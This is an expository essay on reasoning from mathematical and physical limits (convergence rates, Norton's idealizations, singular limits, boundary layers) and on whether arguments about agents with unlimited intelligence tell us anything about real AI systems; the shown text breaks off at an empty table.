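# Reasoning from Limits in Physics and Mathematics, and Arguments about the Limit of Intelligence

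## What it means to reason from a limit

Scientists in many fields study large finite things by asking what would happen if some quantity grew without bound or shrank to zero. Physicists model boiling water as though it contained infinitely many molecules. Population geneticists assume an infinite population so that they can ignore chance fluctuations in gene frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* adds linguists, who treat a language as an infinite set of sentences, and models whose actors plan over an infinite time horizon. The infinite version is easier to calculate with, and its results often match the finite case very closely, but sometimes they do not match at all.

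Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reason in a similar way. They work out how an agent with unlimited intelligence or computing power would behave, and from that draw conclusions about the systems engineers will build. To judge this step, readers need to understand what a limit is and what follows from one.

The *limit parameter* is the quantity that goes to infinity or to zero, such as the number of molecules in a kettle or the computing power of an agent. A *limit property* is the value that a property of the finite systems approaches as the parameter goes to its limit. A *limit system* is a separate object, usually infinite, in which the parameter has its limiting value.

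### The definition

A sequence of numbers v₁, v₂, v₃, … has the limit L if, for every tolerance, all the values from some point on are within that tolerance of L. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |vₙ − L| ≤ ε for all n ≥ N.

N is chosen after the tolerance ε, so a smaller ε may require a larger N. The definition requires only that some N exist, and sets no upper bound on it. For example, 1/n and 1/log₁₀ n both have the limit 0, but 1/n is within 0.01 of zero once n reaches 100, while 1/log₁₀ n gets that close only when n reaches 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians call a function that gives a sufficient N for each tolerance a "modulus of convergence". Knowing L is not enough to determine one.

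Every n in the formula is an ordinary finite number, so "as n goes to infinity" abbreviates a statement about finite sizes, not about an infinitieth term. In a paper on infinite series, Thomas Powell states convergence without even mentioning L: for every ε there is an N beyond which any two terms differ by at most ε. Powell connects this with a 2007 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, which discusses the finite equivalents of many statements about infinity.

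The missing N matters in practice to anyone with a fixed amount of data. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, gives an extreme example using an estimator, which is a rule that turns data into a guess at some unknown quantity. If a good estimator is altered to return 42 whenever the sample has fewer than ten billion observations, its limiting behaviour stays exactly the same, but it is useless for any ordinary sample. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

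### A limit that behaves well

Tossing a fair coin shows a limit at its most helpful. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and average the scores of n independent tosses. The variance of a single toss, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of heads. For a fair coin that is 1/4. Averaging n tosses divides the variance by n, a fact that the French statistician Irenée-Jules Bienaymé used in 1853, as Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, recounts. The square root of the variance measures the typical spread of the average around one half:

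spread = 0.5 / √n

At n = 100 the spread is 0.05, so the share of heads typically lands between 45 and 55 per cent. At n = 10,000 it is 0.005, and at n = 1,000,000 it is 0.0005. The spread has the limit 0. We can't work out from the limit alone how many tosses a given spread requires, but we can from the formula. A spread of ε takes 1/(4ε²) tosses, which is 2,500 for a spread of 0.01 and 250,000 for a spread of 0.001. The spread shrinks slowly, since each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many tosses.

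Even in this favourable case, finding the threshold took work. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli spent more than twenty years on the first proof that the observed frequency of an event settles towards its probability. His nephew Nicolaus oversaw its publication in 1713, after Jacob's death. Seneta stresses that the theorem had two parts, a limit and a way to find how many observations suffice for a stated accuracy. In Bernoulli's own example, someone draws repeatedly from a collection of 30 items of one kind and 20 of another, putting each item back. The problem is to find how many draws will bring the observed share of the first kind within 0.02 of its true share, 0.6, at odds of at least 1,000 to 1.

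Bernoulli proved that about 25,500 draws are enough, according to *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021). Seneta's computer calculation puts the smallest number that works at 6,491. Other methods give other answers to the same question:

| Method | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| General inequality of Bienaymé and Chebyshev | 600,600 |
| Jacob Bernoulli's proof (1713) | about 25,500 |
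| Pafnuty Chebyshev's bound (1846) | 12,242 |
| Approximation by the normal curve | 6,498 |
| Exact calculation | 6,491 |

The limit is the same in every row. A proved threshold guarantees that a given number of draws is enough, but a crude proof can put that number nearly a hundred times too high. The normal curve gives a number within seven draws of the true one, but without a guarantee. Seneta also records how easily the number is left out. Chebyshev complained in 1846 that Siméon Denis Poisson's version of the law gave no bounds on the error, and Joseph Bertrand's later French textbook included only the limit.

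### Three claims that sound alike

"In the limit, half the tosses are heads" can mean at least three things.

A statement about a limit can be a claim about what is eventually true. For any tolerance, once a fair coin has been tossed enough times, the share of heads will very probably be within that tolerance of one half. This claim is only about finite runs, but it doesn't specify how long they must be.

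A statement about a limit can also be a claim about an infinite object. In an endless run of fair coin tosses, the share of heads among the first n tosses converges to one half as n grows, with probability one. This is the strong law of large numbers, and it describes a run that no one could ever complete. Infinite collections also have properties that no finite collection shares. The share of heads among a hundred tosses is the same in whatever order one lists them. But an endless run contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, so one can relist the same tosses in a repeating pattern of two heads and one tail, using every toss exactly once. The share of heads in the new list converges to two thirds.

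People usually need a claim about the finite system at hand, with a stated size and error. For example, in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will lie between 0.45 and 0.55 with a probability of about 73 per cent. Nicolaus Bernoulli took a similar approach when he considered 14,000 trials, each with a success probability of 18/35, and asked how probable it was that the number of successes would be within 163 of the expected 7,200. The modern answer is 99.43 per cent.

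Moving from one of these claims to another takes an extra premise. To apply a result about the limit to a particular finite system, we also need a rate of convergence or a direct check at that system's size. Geyer recommends checking by simulation. In one of his examples, a model of inherited traits, the large-sample formulas needed correction with 500 related individuals but not with 2,000.

Someone who starts from an infinite object has to show that it resembles the corresponding finite objects. Let v(N) be the value of some quantity, such as energy, in a system of size N. The number that v(N) approaches as N grows can differ from the quantity's value in an infinite system, even when both exist. Butterfield (2011) draws this distinction for physics in *Less is Different*.

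A quantity can approach a limit even when there is no infinite system that has the limiting value. Butterfield takes an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, a roulette wheel with equal arcs that alternate between red and black. As the arcs become more numerous and narrower, the probability of red approaches one half, almost regardless of how the croupier tends to spin, but there is no wheel with infinitely many arcs. Even the finite wheels eventually become physically impossible, because their arcs would have to be narrower than an atom. Butterfield thinks the example still works, because red and black are already nearly equally likely on wheels with far fewer arcs, and Butterfield regards this behaviour with finitely many arcs as the physically real one.

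### Extending the pattern to intelligence

An *intelligence-limit argument* is an inference from how an agent behaves as its intelligence grows without bound to how real advanced systems will behave. For example, a person's preferences may be circular, with tea preferred to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Someone making an intelligence-limit argument might reason that a more intelligent agent notices and repairs more of these conflicts, so an agent with unlimited intelligence would have none left. They would conclude that very advanced AI systems will have consistent preferences, and that people can predict what those systems will do by assuming that they pursue a consistent set of goals.

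All three kinds of claim appear in those few sentences. The claim that conflicts dwindle towards zero as intelligence grows is about what happens eventually. The agent with no conflicts left is a limit system. The conclusion is about finite machines, each with a particular amount of computing power and training history. Writers also choose different limit parameters. Some let computing power go to infinity, others foresight, and others the strength of the process that selects the agent.

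In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published an essay about the outlook behind attempts to build a theory of AI on ideal rationality. He was sceptical of such attempts at the time. In a note added in 2020, he wrote that the core of the dispute was how much people think they can learn from "the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence" about real artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

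### Batterman's question

Philosophers of physics have argued about the same thing in cases where experiments can settle more of the facts. The central figure is Robert Batterman, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh who works mainly on the physics of ordinary bulk matter. He asks when a limit explains facts about real, finite things. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues trace the growing interest in infinite idealizations to Batterman's 2002 book, *The Devil in the Details*.

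The main idea of *The Devil in the Details* is asymptotic explanation, which works by leaving out details. Hooker's review of the book illustrates this with pendulums. A causal explanation of one pendulum's motion would include its particular bob, arm and starting push. An asymptotic explanation lets the angle of swing shrink towards zero and identifies which details stop mattering. In that limit, the frequency depends only on the length of the arm, l, and the strength of gravity, g, and is proportional to √(g/l). The material of the bob makes no difference, so the limit explains why very different pendulums of the same length swing at the same frequency.

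Real pendulums swing through angles larger than zero, so their periods are longer than the limiting value. A swing of 10 degrees to either side lengthens the period by about 0.2 per cent, and a swing of 90 degrees lengthens it by about 18 per cent. The limiting value is therefore a good approximation for a grandfather clock but not for a playground swing at full height.

An argument about the limit of intelligence is meant to work in a similar way. Two AI systems may differ in design and training as much as two pendulums differ in material, and the argument holds only if those differences stop mattering as intelligence grows.

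Batterman makes stronger claims than the pendulum example requires. In Hooker's summary, Batterman holds that asymptotic explanation is quite distinct from causal explanation, and that scientists cannot describe the patterns near certain limits without borrowing concepts from the limiting theory. The standard example is the rainbow. Its fine structure consists of light waves, but the waves gather along curves, called caustics, that only the older theory of light rays defines. Batterman also regards such patterns as a new form of emergence that undermines traditional accounts of how one theory reduces to another. Hooker admires the treatment of limits but doubts the philosophical conclusions, objecting that needing a word like "caustic" does not settle what exists.

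The sharpest disputes concern the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. The philosopher Craig Callender argued that using this limit leads to mistakes. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman (2004) defends its use against him, even at critical points, where the limit stops being well behaved. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) argues that we need to explain why systems with different small-scale details behave alike on a large scale. More recently, Batterman has lectured on deep neural networks, the kind of system behind current AI.

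Part of the disagreement is about whether a limit gives an inexact description of the real system or a second, idealized system that stands in for it. Norton (2012) draws this distinction in *Approximation and Idealization*.

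## Properties in the limit and systems at the limit

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, defines an *approximation* as an inexact description of the system under study, called the target. He defines an *idealization* as a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

Take a stone that falls from rest through a thin gas. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient, its speed after time t is

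v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in the fall, the first term makes up nearly all of the sum, so v = gt is an approximation of the stone's speed. An imaginary second stone, falling in a vacuum, has a speed of exactly gt, and that stone is an idealization. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.01 per second, gt is about 0.5 per cent too high for the stone in air after one second. After 100 seconds, gt is 980 metres per second, while the stone's real speed would be about 619.

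Whether something works as an idealization depends on the property being studied. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how blocks stack, but not how they float.

An idealization always yields an approximation, since one can drop the imagined system, such as a stone falling in a vacuum, and keep the formula. But an approximation does not always yield an idealization. A colony of bacteria grows roughly as n(t) = n(0)e^(kt). The formula is inexact because the number of bacteria is always whole, and the relative error shrinks as the colony gets larger. An infinite colony cannot serve as the idealization, however, because the formula then reduces to "infinity equals infinity", which contains no information about growth.

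### Three shapes

Norton uses the ratio of surface area to volume of solid shapes to show how a limit property can fail to match a limit system.

A capsule consists of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a half-ball of radius 1 on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ends make up a smaller share of both, and the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2. The limit system is an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. Its surface area and volume are both infinite, so Norton defines their ratio using longer and longer finite pieces of the cylinder, which also gives 2. Here the limit property and the limit system agree, and the infinite cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule.

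A sphere of radius r has surface area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its surface-to-volume ratio is 3/r, which tends to 0 as the sphere grows in every direction. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because a sphere consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart. The limit property still describes large spheres well, but no limit system has it.

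Finally, stretching the unit sphere in one direction only produces an ellipsoid with half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limit system is again the infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2.

| Size (a or r) | Capsule | Sphere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.571 | 3 | 3 |
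| 10 | 2.118 | 0.3 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 0.03 | 2.356 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 0.003 | 2.356 |
| Limit property | 2 | 0 | 2.356 |
| Ratio of the limit system | 2 | no such system | 2 |

The ellipsoid's ratio does not converge to 2 because an ellipsoid tapers. Halfway from the middle to a tip, its radius is 0.87, however long the ellipsoid is. But at a fixed distance from the middle, such as five units, the radius approaches 1 as the ellipsoid lengthens. The infinite cylinder matches this limit at every fixed distance but has no taper. Using the cylinder's ratio to estimate a long ellipsoid's surface from its volume therefore gives a result 15 per cent too low, and the error does not shrink as the ellipsoid lengthens.

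### A chain that moves by itself

Norton's main physical example is a row of equal masses in which a spring joins each mass to the next, a simple model of a crystal. Let xₙ be the displacement of mass n from its resting place. With masses and spring strengths of 1, Newton's law gives

d²xₙ/dt² = (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that at time 0 every mass is at rest in its equilibrium position. A finite chain will stay at rest forever, but the same equations allow an infinite chain either to stay at rest or to start moving.

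To show this, Norton picks a motion for masses 1 and 2, namely (1/t)e^(−1/t) for times after 0. This function starts very gently. The displacement and all its rates of change are zero at time 0, and the displacement reaches only 0.00045 at time 0.1 and 0.37 at time 1. Rearranging Newton's law then gives the motion that mass 3 must have if mass 2 is to move in this way:

x₃ = d²x₂/dt² + 2x₂ − x₁

Mass 3 also starts at rest in its place, because everything on the right-hand side is zero at time 0. The motions of masses 2 and 3 determine the motion of mass 4, and so on without end in both directions. Every mass obeys Newton's law at every moment, yet the chain starts moving with no outside cause. Its starting state does not determine its future, and it does not conserve energy. The construction fails for a finite chain because the last mass has no next neighbour to push it.

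Every finite chain, however long, is deterministic and conserves energy. These are therefore limit properties, and the infinite chain has neither of them.

Physicists can repair such systems. The mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford ruled out similar behaviour in an infinite collection of hard spheres by restricting how far the spheres may move. Norton points out that physicists know which behaviour to rule out only because they already know how finite systems behave. He also worries, in *Infinite Idealizations* (2012), that there may be other unwanted behaviour that nobody has yet thought to exclude.

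### When no system fits

The growing sphere also has counterparts in physics. In the continuum limit, the number of particles goes to infinity while the total volume and the fraction filled by matter stay fixed, so the particles shrink. If matter fills half the volume, this process does not produce a smooth substance of density one half. Norton compares it with halftone printing, in which small black and white squares look grey from a distance. However small the squares get, each point is black or white. As they shrink, the colour at some points never settles, and at one such point it keeps repeating the sequence white, white, black, black. The average darkness of a patch tends to one half, but the sequence of patterns does not lead to a grey square.

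In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton makes a similar argument about reversible heat transfer, a standard idea in thermodynamics. Suppose 100 units of heat pass from a body at temperature 10 to a cooler one. If the cooler body is at 9, the transfer takes one unit of time and creates 1.11 units of entropy, which here measures lost capacity to do work. At 9.9, the transfer takes 10 units of time and creates 0.101 units of entropy, and at 9.99 it takes 100 units of time and creates 0.010 units of entropy. In the limit, the temperature difference and the entropy created are both 0, while the heat passed is still 100. But heat doesn't flow between bodies at the same temperature, however long one waits, so no possible process has all three of these values, even though they describe slow transfers accurately.

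Giovanni Valente's *On the Paradox of Reversible Processes in Thermodynamics* disputes Norton's treatment of this case, drawing on work by the physicist Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjeva. Valente distinguishes the curve of equilibrium states in a textbook diagram, which is not a process, from sequences of equilibrium states that real processes can follow closely. On both Norton's and Valente's accounts, the textbook curve does not represent anything two bodies could do.

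### Should physicists give up the infinite system?

Bouatta and Butterfield (2012), in *On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit*, compare Norton's scheme with a similar one that Butterfield had developed independently. They note that each of Norton's three cases concerns a single property, while a theory usually contains many, so the same infinite system can be a good guide to one property but not to another. For example, the infinite chain is a good guide to how a crystal can stay at rest but is misleading about whether it must.

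Norton concludes that physicists and philosophers should demote many infinite idealizations to approximations, because anyone who reaches an infinite system by way of finite ones has already found the limit properties. The infinite system then either has those properties, and adds nothing to the description of the target, or lacks them, and is misleading. Norton applies this conclusion to renormalization, a method for explaining why different materials behave alike near critical points. Wu (2021) also argues in *Explaining Universality* that the key to such explanations need not involve infinite systems.

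Norton's argument is less decisive when a theorist solves the infinite system first. Butterfield defends infinite models as mathematically convenient and accurate enough. An infinite crystal, for example, has no edges to complicate the calculation. Norton replies that the edges of a finite crystal may be what stops disturbances from arriving from infinitely far away.

### Strevens and the infinite population

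Strevens (2019), in *The structure of asymptotic idealization*, argues that Norton's demotion leaves out something scientists do. Many idealizations are simple, in that a scientist just changes a number in a realistic model, for example by setting air resistance to zero. Strevens asks what happens when there is no suitable number to change, using an example from population genetics.

*Genetic drift* is change in gene frequencies through chance. Biologists often want to leave it out of a model because it is irrelevant to what they are explaining. For example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists in regions with malaria because one copy protects against malaria, even though two copies cause the anaemia. A model of natural selection without drift is enough to explain this.

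Biologists can easily remove mutation from the model by setting its probability to zero. Drift has no such parameter. It arises in reproduction, when a parent with two versions of a gene passes on one or the other, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Changing these probabilities to 0 and 100 would end the uncertainty, but the parent would then always pass on the same version. Biologists want to keep the average result and remove only the scatter around it.

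Genetic drift weakens as a population grows. Suppose half of a population has variant A and half has variant B, and A's advantage raises its expected share in the next generation to 60 per cent. If each member of that generation independently has a 60 per cent chance of being an A, the typical spread around the expected share is √(0.24/n), where n is the population size. That is about 15 percentage points for 10 individuals, 5 for 100, 1.5 for 1,000 and 0.05 for a million. The spread approaches zero as n grows without bound, which is why textbooks say that an infinite population has no drift.

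A literally infinite population does not work either, because if it contains infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs, no particular share of it is A. As with the relisted coin tosses, the share depends on the order in which the members are listed, and organisms, unlike tosses, have no natural order. The philosopher Marshall Abrams made this point in 2006, and he again treats a literally infinite population as incoherent in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift* (2024).

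Strevens considers three responses. First, biologists could admit a mistake and say only that drift is very probably small in large populations. They would then use the model without chance to estimate what a more realistic model predicts, which is roughly what Norton recommends. Strevens objects that biologists use such models to explain evolution as well as to calculate. Second, biologists could number the organisms so that limiting shares exist. This would work mathematically, but biologists don't do it and see no need to.

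Strevens prefers a third response, *asymptotic extrapolation*. One starts with the realistic model for a population of 10 and rewrites it without the number 10, using only the present share of A and the probability of each possible share in the next generation. One does the same for 25, 50, 100 and so on, then chooses a measure of how similar two such models are and finds the model that the sequence approaches. In this limiting model, the next generation has exactly the expected share with probability one. Every model in the sequence comes from a finite population, so the method never requires a realistic model of an infinite one.

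This procedure gives a complete set of rules for calculating the shares in every later generation, not just a single limiting number, and the rules can include complications such as age structure. The procedure also works for mutation, where geneticists sometimes assume that a gene has infinitely many possible versions, all equally likely to arise. No ordinary probability distribution fits that description, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. But if there are n possible versions and k of them have already occurred, the chance that a mutation recreates an old one is roughly k/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. Geneticists can put that 0 into the model and leave out the impossible distribution.

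Strevens also thinks that scientists often set a quantity to zero or infinity to tell one another that some factor is irrelevant. For example, they say "the population is infinite" to mean that drift makes no difference to the outcome under discussion.

Much of this is compatible with Norton's view, as Strevens acknowledges. Both deny that a biologist can put infinity into the realistic model, and both derive the useful result from finite populations alone. Strevens concedes that nothing in the limiting model represents an infinite number of organisms, and that calling it a model of an infinite population is a convention. They disagree about whether the limiting model is explanatory or only a tool for calculation. That disagreement matters for theories of explanation, but neither position justifies predicting a finite population's behaviour from the limit alone.

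The model without chance can make badly wrong predictions. If neither variant has an advantage, the model predicts that a population split evenly between A and B will stay that way forever. In a standard model of 1,000 organisms that each carry one copy of the gene, chance alone eliminates one of the variants after about 1,400 generations on average. A larger population delays this but does not prevent it. Strevens's account allows for such cases, since he recommends the limiting model only where drift is irrelevant to the question.

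### Testing a conclusion

Norton and Strevens both give reason to ask whether a conclusion depends on the limit property or on the limit system. The claim that very long ellipsoids have a ratio near 2.36 depends on the limit property, and the table shows that it already holds to within 1 per cent at a half-length of 10. Anyone who claims instead that the ratio is near 2 is relying on the limit system, and has to show first that the system exists and then that it agrees with the finite shapes on this property.

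Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe how physicists carry out such checks. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as taking up no room and exerting no forces on each other. The more realistic van der Waals equation adds a term for each:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for the room they take up. When both corrections are small, as at low pressure and high temperature, the simple law is reliable. Sometimes no adjustable parameter links the ideal case to the realistic one. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions, so the conclusion no longer depended on the symmetric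 models.

The same check applies to the intelligence-limit argument about circular preferences. It uses a limit property to predict that a very powerful system will have few conflicts, and a limit system to predict that it will behave like an agent with none. A system with very few conflicts could still behave quite differently from an agent with none if those conflicts affect its most important choices. Arguments that start from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined and that no computer can run, also rely on a limit system.

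## Regular and singular limits

A limit is *regular* if behaviour at the limiting value of the parameter agrees with behaviour close to it, as with the surface-to-volume ratio of Norton's capsules. In a *singular* limit, behaviour at the limiting value differs in kind from behaviour arbitrarily close to it. Norton's chain of masses and springs has a singular limit because it can start moving by itself only if it is infinite.

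Michael Berry, a physicist who has studied singular limits for much of his career, introduces them in *Singular Limits* (2002) with the example of a person who bites into an apple and finds part of a maggot. The smaller the part, the more of the maggot the person has eaten, so finding no maggot ought to be the worst case. It isn't, because the apple may have had no maggot in it, and this makes the limit singular. Berry thinks most limits in physics are singular too.

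### A root that disappears

Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, explains the distinction with a quadratic equation:

εx² + x − 1 = 0

For any positive ε, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two roots, x = (−1 ± √(1 + 4ε))/(2ε). When ε is zero, the equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has one root.

| ε | Root near 1 | Other root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | −10.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | −100.99 |
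| 0.001 | 0.999 | −1,001.00 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

Setting ε to zero gives a good estimate of one root but does not show that the other exists, because the term εx² is small at the first root and large at the second. With ε = 0.01, the term is about 0.0098 at x = 0.990, so leaving it out changes that root only slightly. At x = −100.99 it is about 102, the largest term in the equation, because x² is large enough to outweigh the small coefficient.

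The equation x² + x − ε = 0, by contrast, has a regular limit. Its roots are 0.0099 and −1.0099 at ε = 0.01, and 0 and −1 at ε = 0. A small parameter that multiplies the highest power in an equation is therefore one warning sign of a singular limit, because setting it to zero leaves a simpler kind of equation with fewer solutions. Some limits are singular for other reasons.

Substituting x = y/ε into the singular equation and multiplying by ε gives the regular equation, y² + y − ε = 0. Its root near y = −1 corresponds to the missing root of the singular equation, at roughly x = −1/ε. So a limit can be singular for one quantity and regular for another within the same problem.

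### One threshold or many

As n grows, xⁿ tends to 0 if 0 ≤ x < 1 and stays at 1 if x = 1. At n = 100, xⁿ is 0.00003 at x = 0.9, 0.37 at x = 0.99 and 0.90 at x = 0.999, although the limit is 0 at all three.

To get xⁿ below 0.01, n has to reach 44 at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999. Each x below 1 has its own threshold, and the thresholds grow without bound as x approaches 1. *Uniform convergence* means that one threshold works for every x. The convergence is uniform between 0 and 0.9, where n = 44 is always enough, but not between 0 and 1, because however large n is, xⁿ is still close to 1 for some x below 1.

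When convergence is not uniform, the limit can also lack a property that every function in the sequence has. The graph of each xⁿ is an unbroken curve, but the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. Uniform convergence rules out such a jump, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

The radius of Norton's lengthening ellipsoid also converges non-uniformly, because of the tapering ends.

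### Two limits at once

Many problems have two parameters that can both become large, and the answer may depend on which one goes to infinity first. For example, n/(n + t) tends to 1 if n goes to infinity with t fixed, but to 0 if t goes to infinity with n fixed. Limits whose order changes the answer are called *non-commuting*. When n and t are both finite, the fraction depends on their ratio. With n = 1,000, it is about 0.99 at t = 10, 0.5 at t = 1,000 and about 0.01 at t = 100,000.

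Genetic drift behaves in much the same way, with n as the population size and t as the number of generations. If n goes to infinity first, two equally fit variants of a gene both survive, but if t goes to infinity first, one of them dies out.

*Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) describes a more surprising case, Saturn's potato-shaped moon Hyperion. Classical mechanics is the limit of quantum mechanics in which Planck's constant h is negligible compared with quantities in the system that have the same units. Hyperion's angular momentum is roughly 10⁵⁸ in quantum units, so h ought to be negligible. But Hyperion also tumbles chaotically, and small differences in its motion grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 days.

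An isolated quantum system of this kind cannot stay chaotic forever, because h sets a limit to how fine the detail of its motion can become. Berry estimates when this would begin to matter:

100 days × ln(10⁵⁸) ≈ 37 years

The time quantum effects would take to suppress Hyperion's chaos depends on the natural logarithm of 10⁵⁸, which is only about 134, although 10⁵⁸ itself looks infinite for practical purposes. Astronomers still expect Hyperion's motion to remain chaotic. Sunlight constantly strikes the moon and destroys these delicate quantum effects within about 10⁻⁵³ seconds, on Berry's very rough estimate. The classical prediction is right, but Hyperion's size alone does not explain why.

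### Slow bodies and short waves

Batterman's main examples are pairs of physical theories. In special relativity, a body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the series for the factor that multiplies mv, and with it the momentum becomes

p = mv × (1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …)

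Newton's formula, p = mv, is the first term when relativistic momentum is expanded in powers of v/c. The remaining terms add about 0.5 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, and less than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner. These corrections approach zero smoothly as v/c does, so the limit is regular.

The physicist Fritz Rohrlich had put the relation between wave optics and ray optics in the same class, with the wavelength of light as the small parameter. Batterman disagrees, and an example of Berry's shows why. Two beams of light, each of intensity 1 and wavelength λ, travel in opposite directions and overlap. At position x their combined intensity is

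I(x) = 4 cos²(2πx/λ)

The two beams, each of intensity 1, interfere to make bright and dark bands, with intensities from 0 to 4, at a spacing of λ/2. Ray optics has no interference, so it predicts an intensity of 1 + 1 = 2 everywhere. Shortening the wavelength packs the bands closer together, but the intensity at a typical point keeps swinging between 0 and 4 instead of approaching 2. So one cannot write the intensity as 2 plus corrections that shrink with λ, as one can write relativistic momentum as mv plus corrections. Batterman finds the same obstacle in the general formula for short waves, which also gives an infinite intensity along caustics.

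Yet two lamps do light a wall twice as brightly as one. Berry credits the explanation to Thomas Young, who told a critic about two centuries ago that the bands existed but were far too fine to see. An eye or a camera averages over many of them. With a wavelength of 500 nanometres, averaging Berry's formula over a strip one millimetre wide gives an intensity between 1.9998 and 2.0002. So the average has a regular limit, although the intensity at a point does not. The order of limits matters here too, because shortening the wavelength with the strip fixed gives 2, but narrowing the strip with the wavelength fixed can give anything from 0 to 4.

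### How a little viscosity causes drag

Viscosity is a fluid's internal friction. In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that there is no drag on a body moving steadily through an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity. *World without Viscosity* (2026) explains that this is because the pressure pushes equally on the front and back of the body. Air and water have very little viscosity, but the drag on a cyclist riding into a wind is not close to zero.

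The Reynolds number, Re = VD/ν, measures how little viscosity matters, where V is the speed, D the width of the body and ν the viscosity. As ν goes to zero, Re goes to infinity. For a smooth ball, the drag coefficient (the drag relative to the push of the oncoming flow) stays at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 while Re rises from 1,000 to 200,000. At higher Re it drops sharply and then partly recovers, but it does not appear to approach zero.

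The German physicist Ludwig Prandtl found the main reason in 1904. Fluid that touches a solid surface does not slide along it, so the speed must rise from zero at the surface to its full value further out. At low viscosity it does so within a very thin *boundary layer*. The simplest equation with such a layer describes flow along a porous wall that steadily sucks in fluid. If y is the speed of the flow at distance x from the wall, then in suitable units

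εy″ + y′ = 0, with y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1

Here y′ is the rate at which the speed changes with distance, y″ is the rate at which y′ changes, and ε stands for the viscosity. For small ε the solution is very nearly y = 1 − e^(−x/ε). At ε = 0.01, the speed reaches 63 per cent of its full value at x = 0.01 and 99 per cent at x = 0.05. If ε is exactly zero, the equation becomes y′ = 0, so the speed is the same everywhere and cannot be both 0 at the wall and 1 further out.

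The viscous term stays important because y″ becomes very large in the layer. Close to the wall y″ is about −1/ε², so εy″ is about −1/ε, which is as large as y′. The same thing happened with εx² at the missing root. On an ordinary surface, the thickness of the layer is proportional to the square root of the viscosity. Dividing the viscosity by 100 makes the layer ten times thinner and the second derivative a hundred times larger, so the viscous force on a given volume of fluid in the layer stays about the same.

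Most of the drag on a ball comes from a difference in pressure between its front and back. The fluid slowed in the thin layer has too little momentum to follow the surface round to the back, where the pressure rises, so it breaks away and leaves a churning wake with low pressure behind the ball. Friction in the layer alone could not account for the drag, because the total friction on the surface falls as the layer thins.

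All this explains drag at any finite Reynolds number. Whether drag survives in the limit of infinite Reynolds number is a harder question, which Eyink and Quan (2025) call the new d'Alembert paradox in *Weak-Strong Uniqueness and Extreme Wall Events at High Reynolds Number*. Experiments suggest that it does. A companion paper, *Weak-Strong Uniqueness and the d'Alembert Paradox* (Quan and Eyink, 2025), proves that the real flow would converge to d'Alembert's, and the average drag would vanish, if the flow started close enough to d'Alembert's and if friction along the surface, in the direction of the stream, vanished in the limit. Eyink and Quan doubt that this friction does vanish, because simulations of a suddenly accelerated disk show no obvious tendency towards d'Alembert's flow, but they accept that convincing evidence would need much higher Reynolds numbers.

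They also develop a conjecture by the physicist Lars Onsager that the zero-viscosity equations also have rougher solutions, which include a wake and produce drag. If this is right, the zero-viscosity equations describe the limit well after all, and the error lies in choosing d'Alembert's smooth solution. There may thus be more than one candidate for the limit system, and a theorist who finds one still has to show that the finite systems approach it.

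### Series that improve and then get worse

When a limit is regular, adding more correction terms usually makes an estimate better. Near a singular limit this can fail. Take the integral

F(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t)/(1 + xt) dt

For small x, one can expand 1/(1 + xt) as 1 − xt + x²t² − … and integrate each term separately. The integral of tⁿe^(−t) from 0 to infinity is n!, so the result is

F(x) = 1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …

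and the size of the nth term is n!xⁿ. Each term is nx times the size of the one before. At x = 0.1 the terms shrink until n reaches about 10, and then they grow. The true value of F(0.1) is 0.915633.

| Last term included (n) | Size of that term | Sum so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
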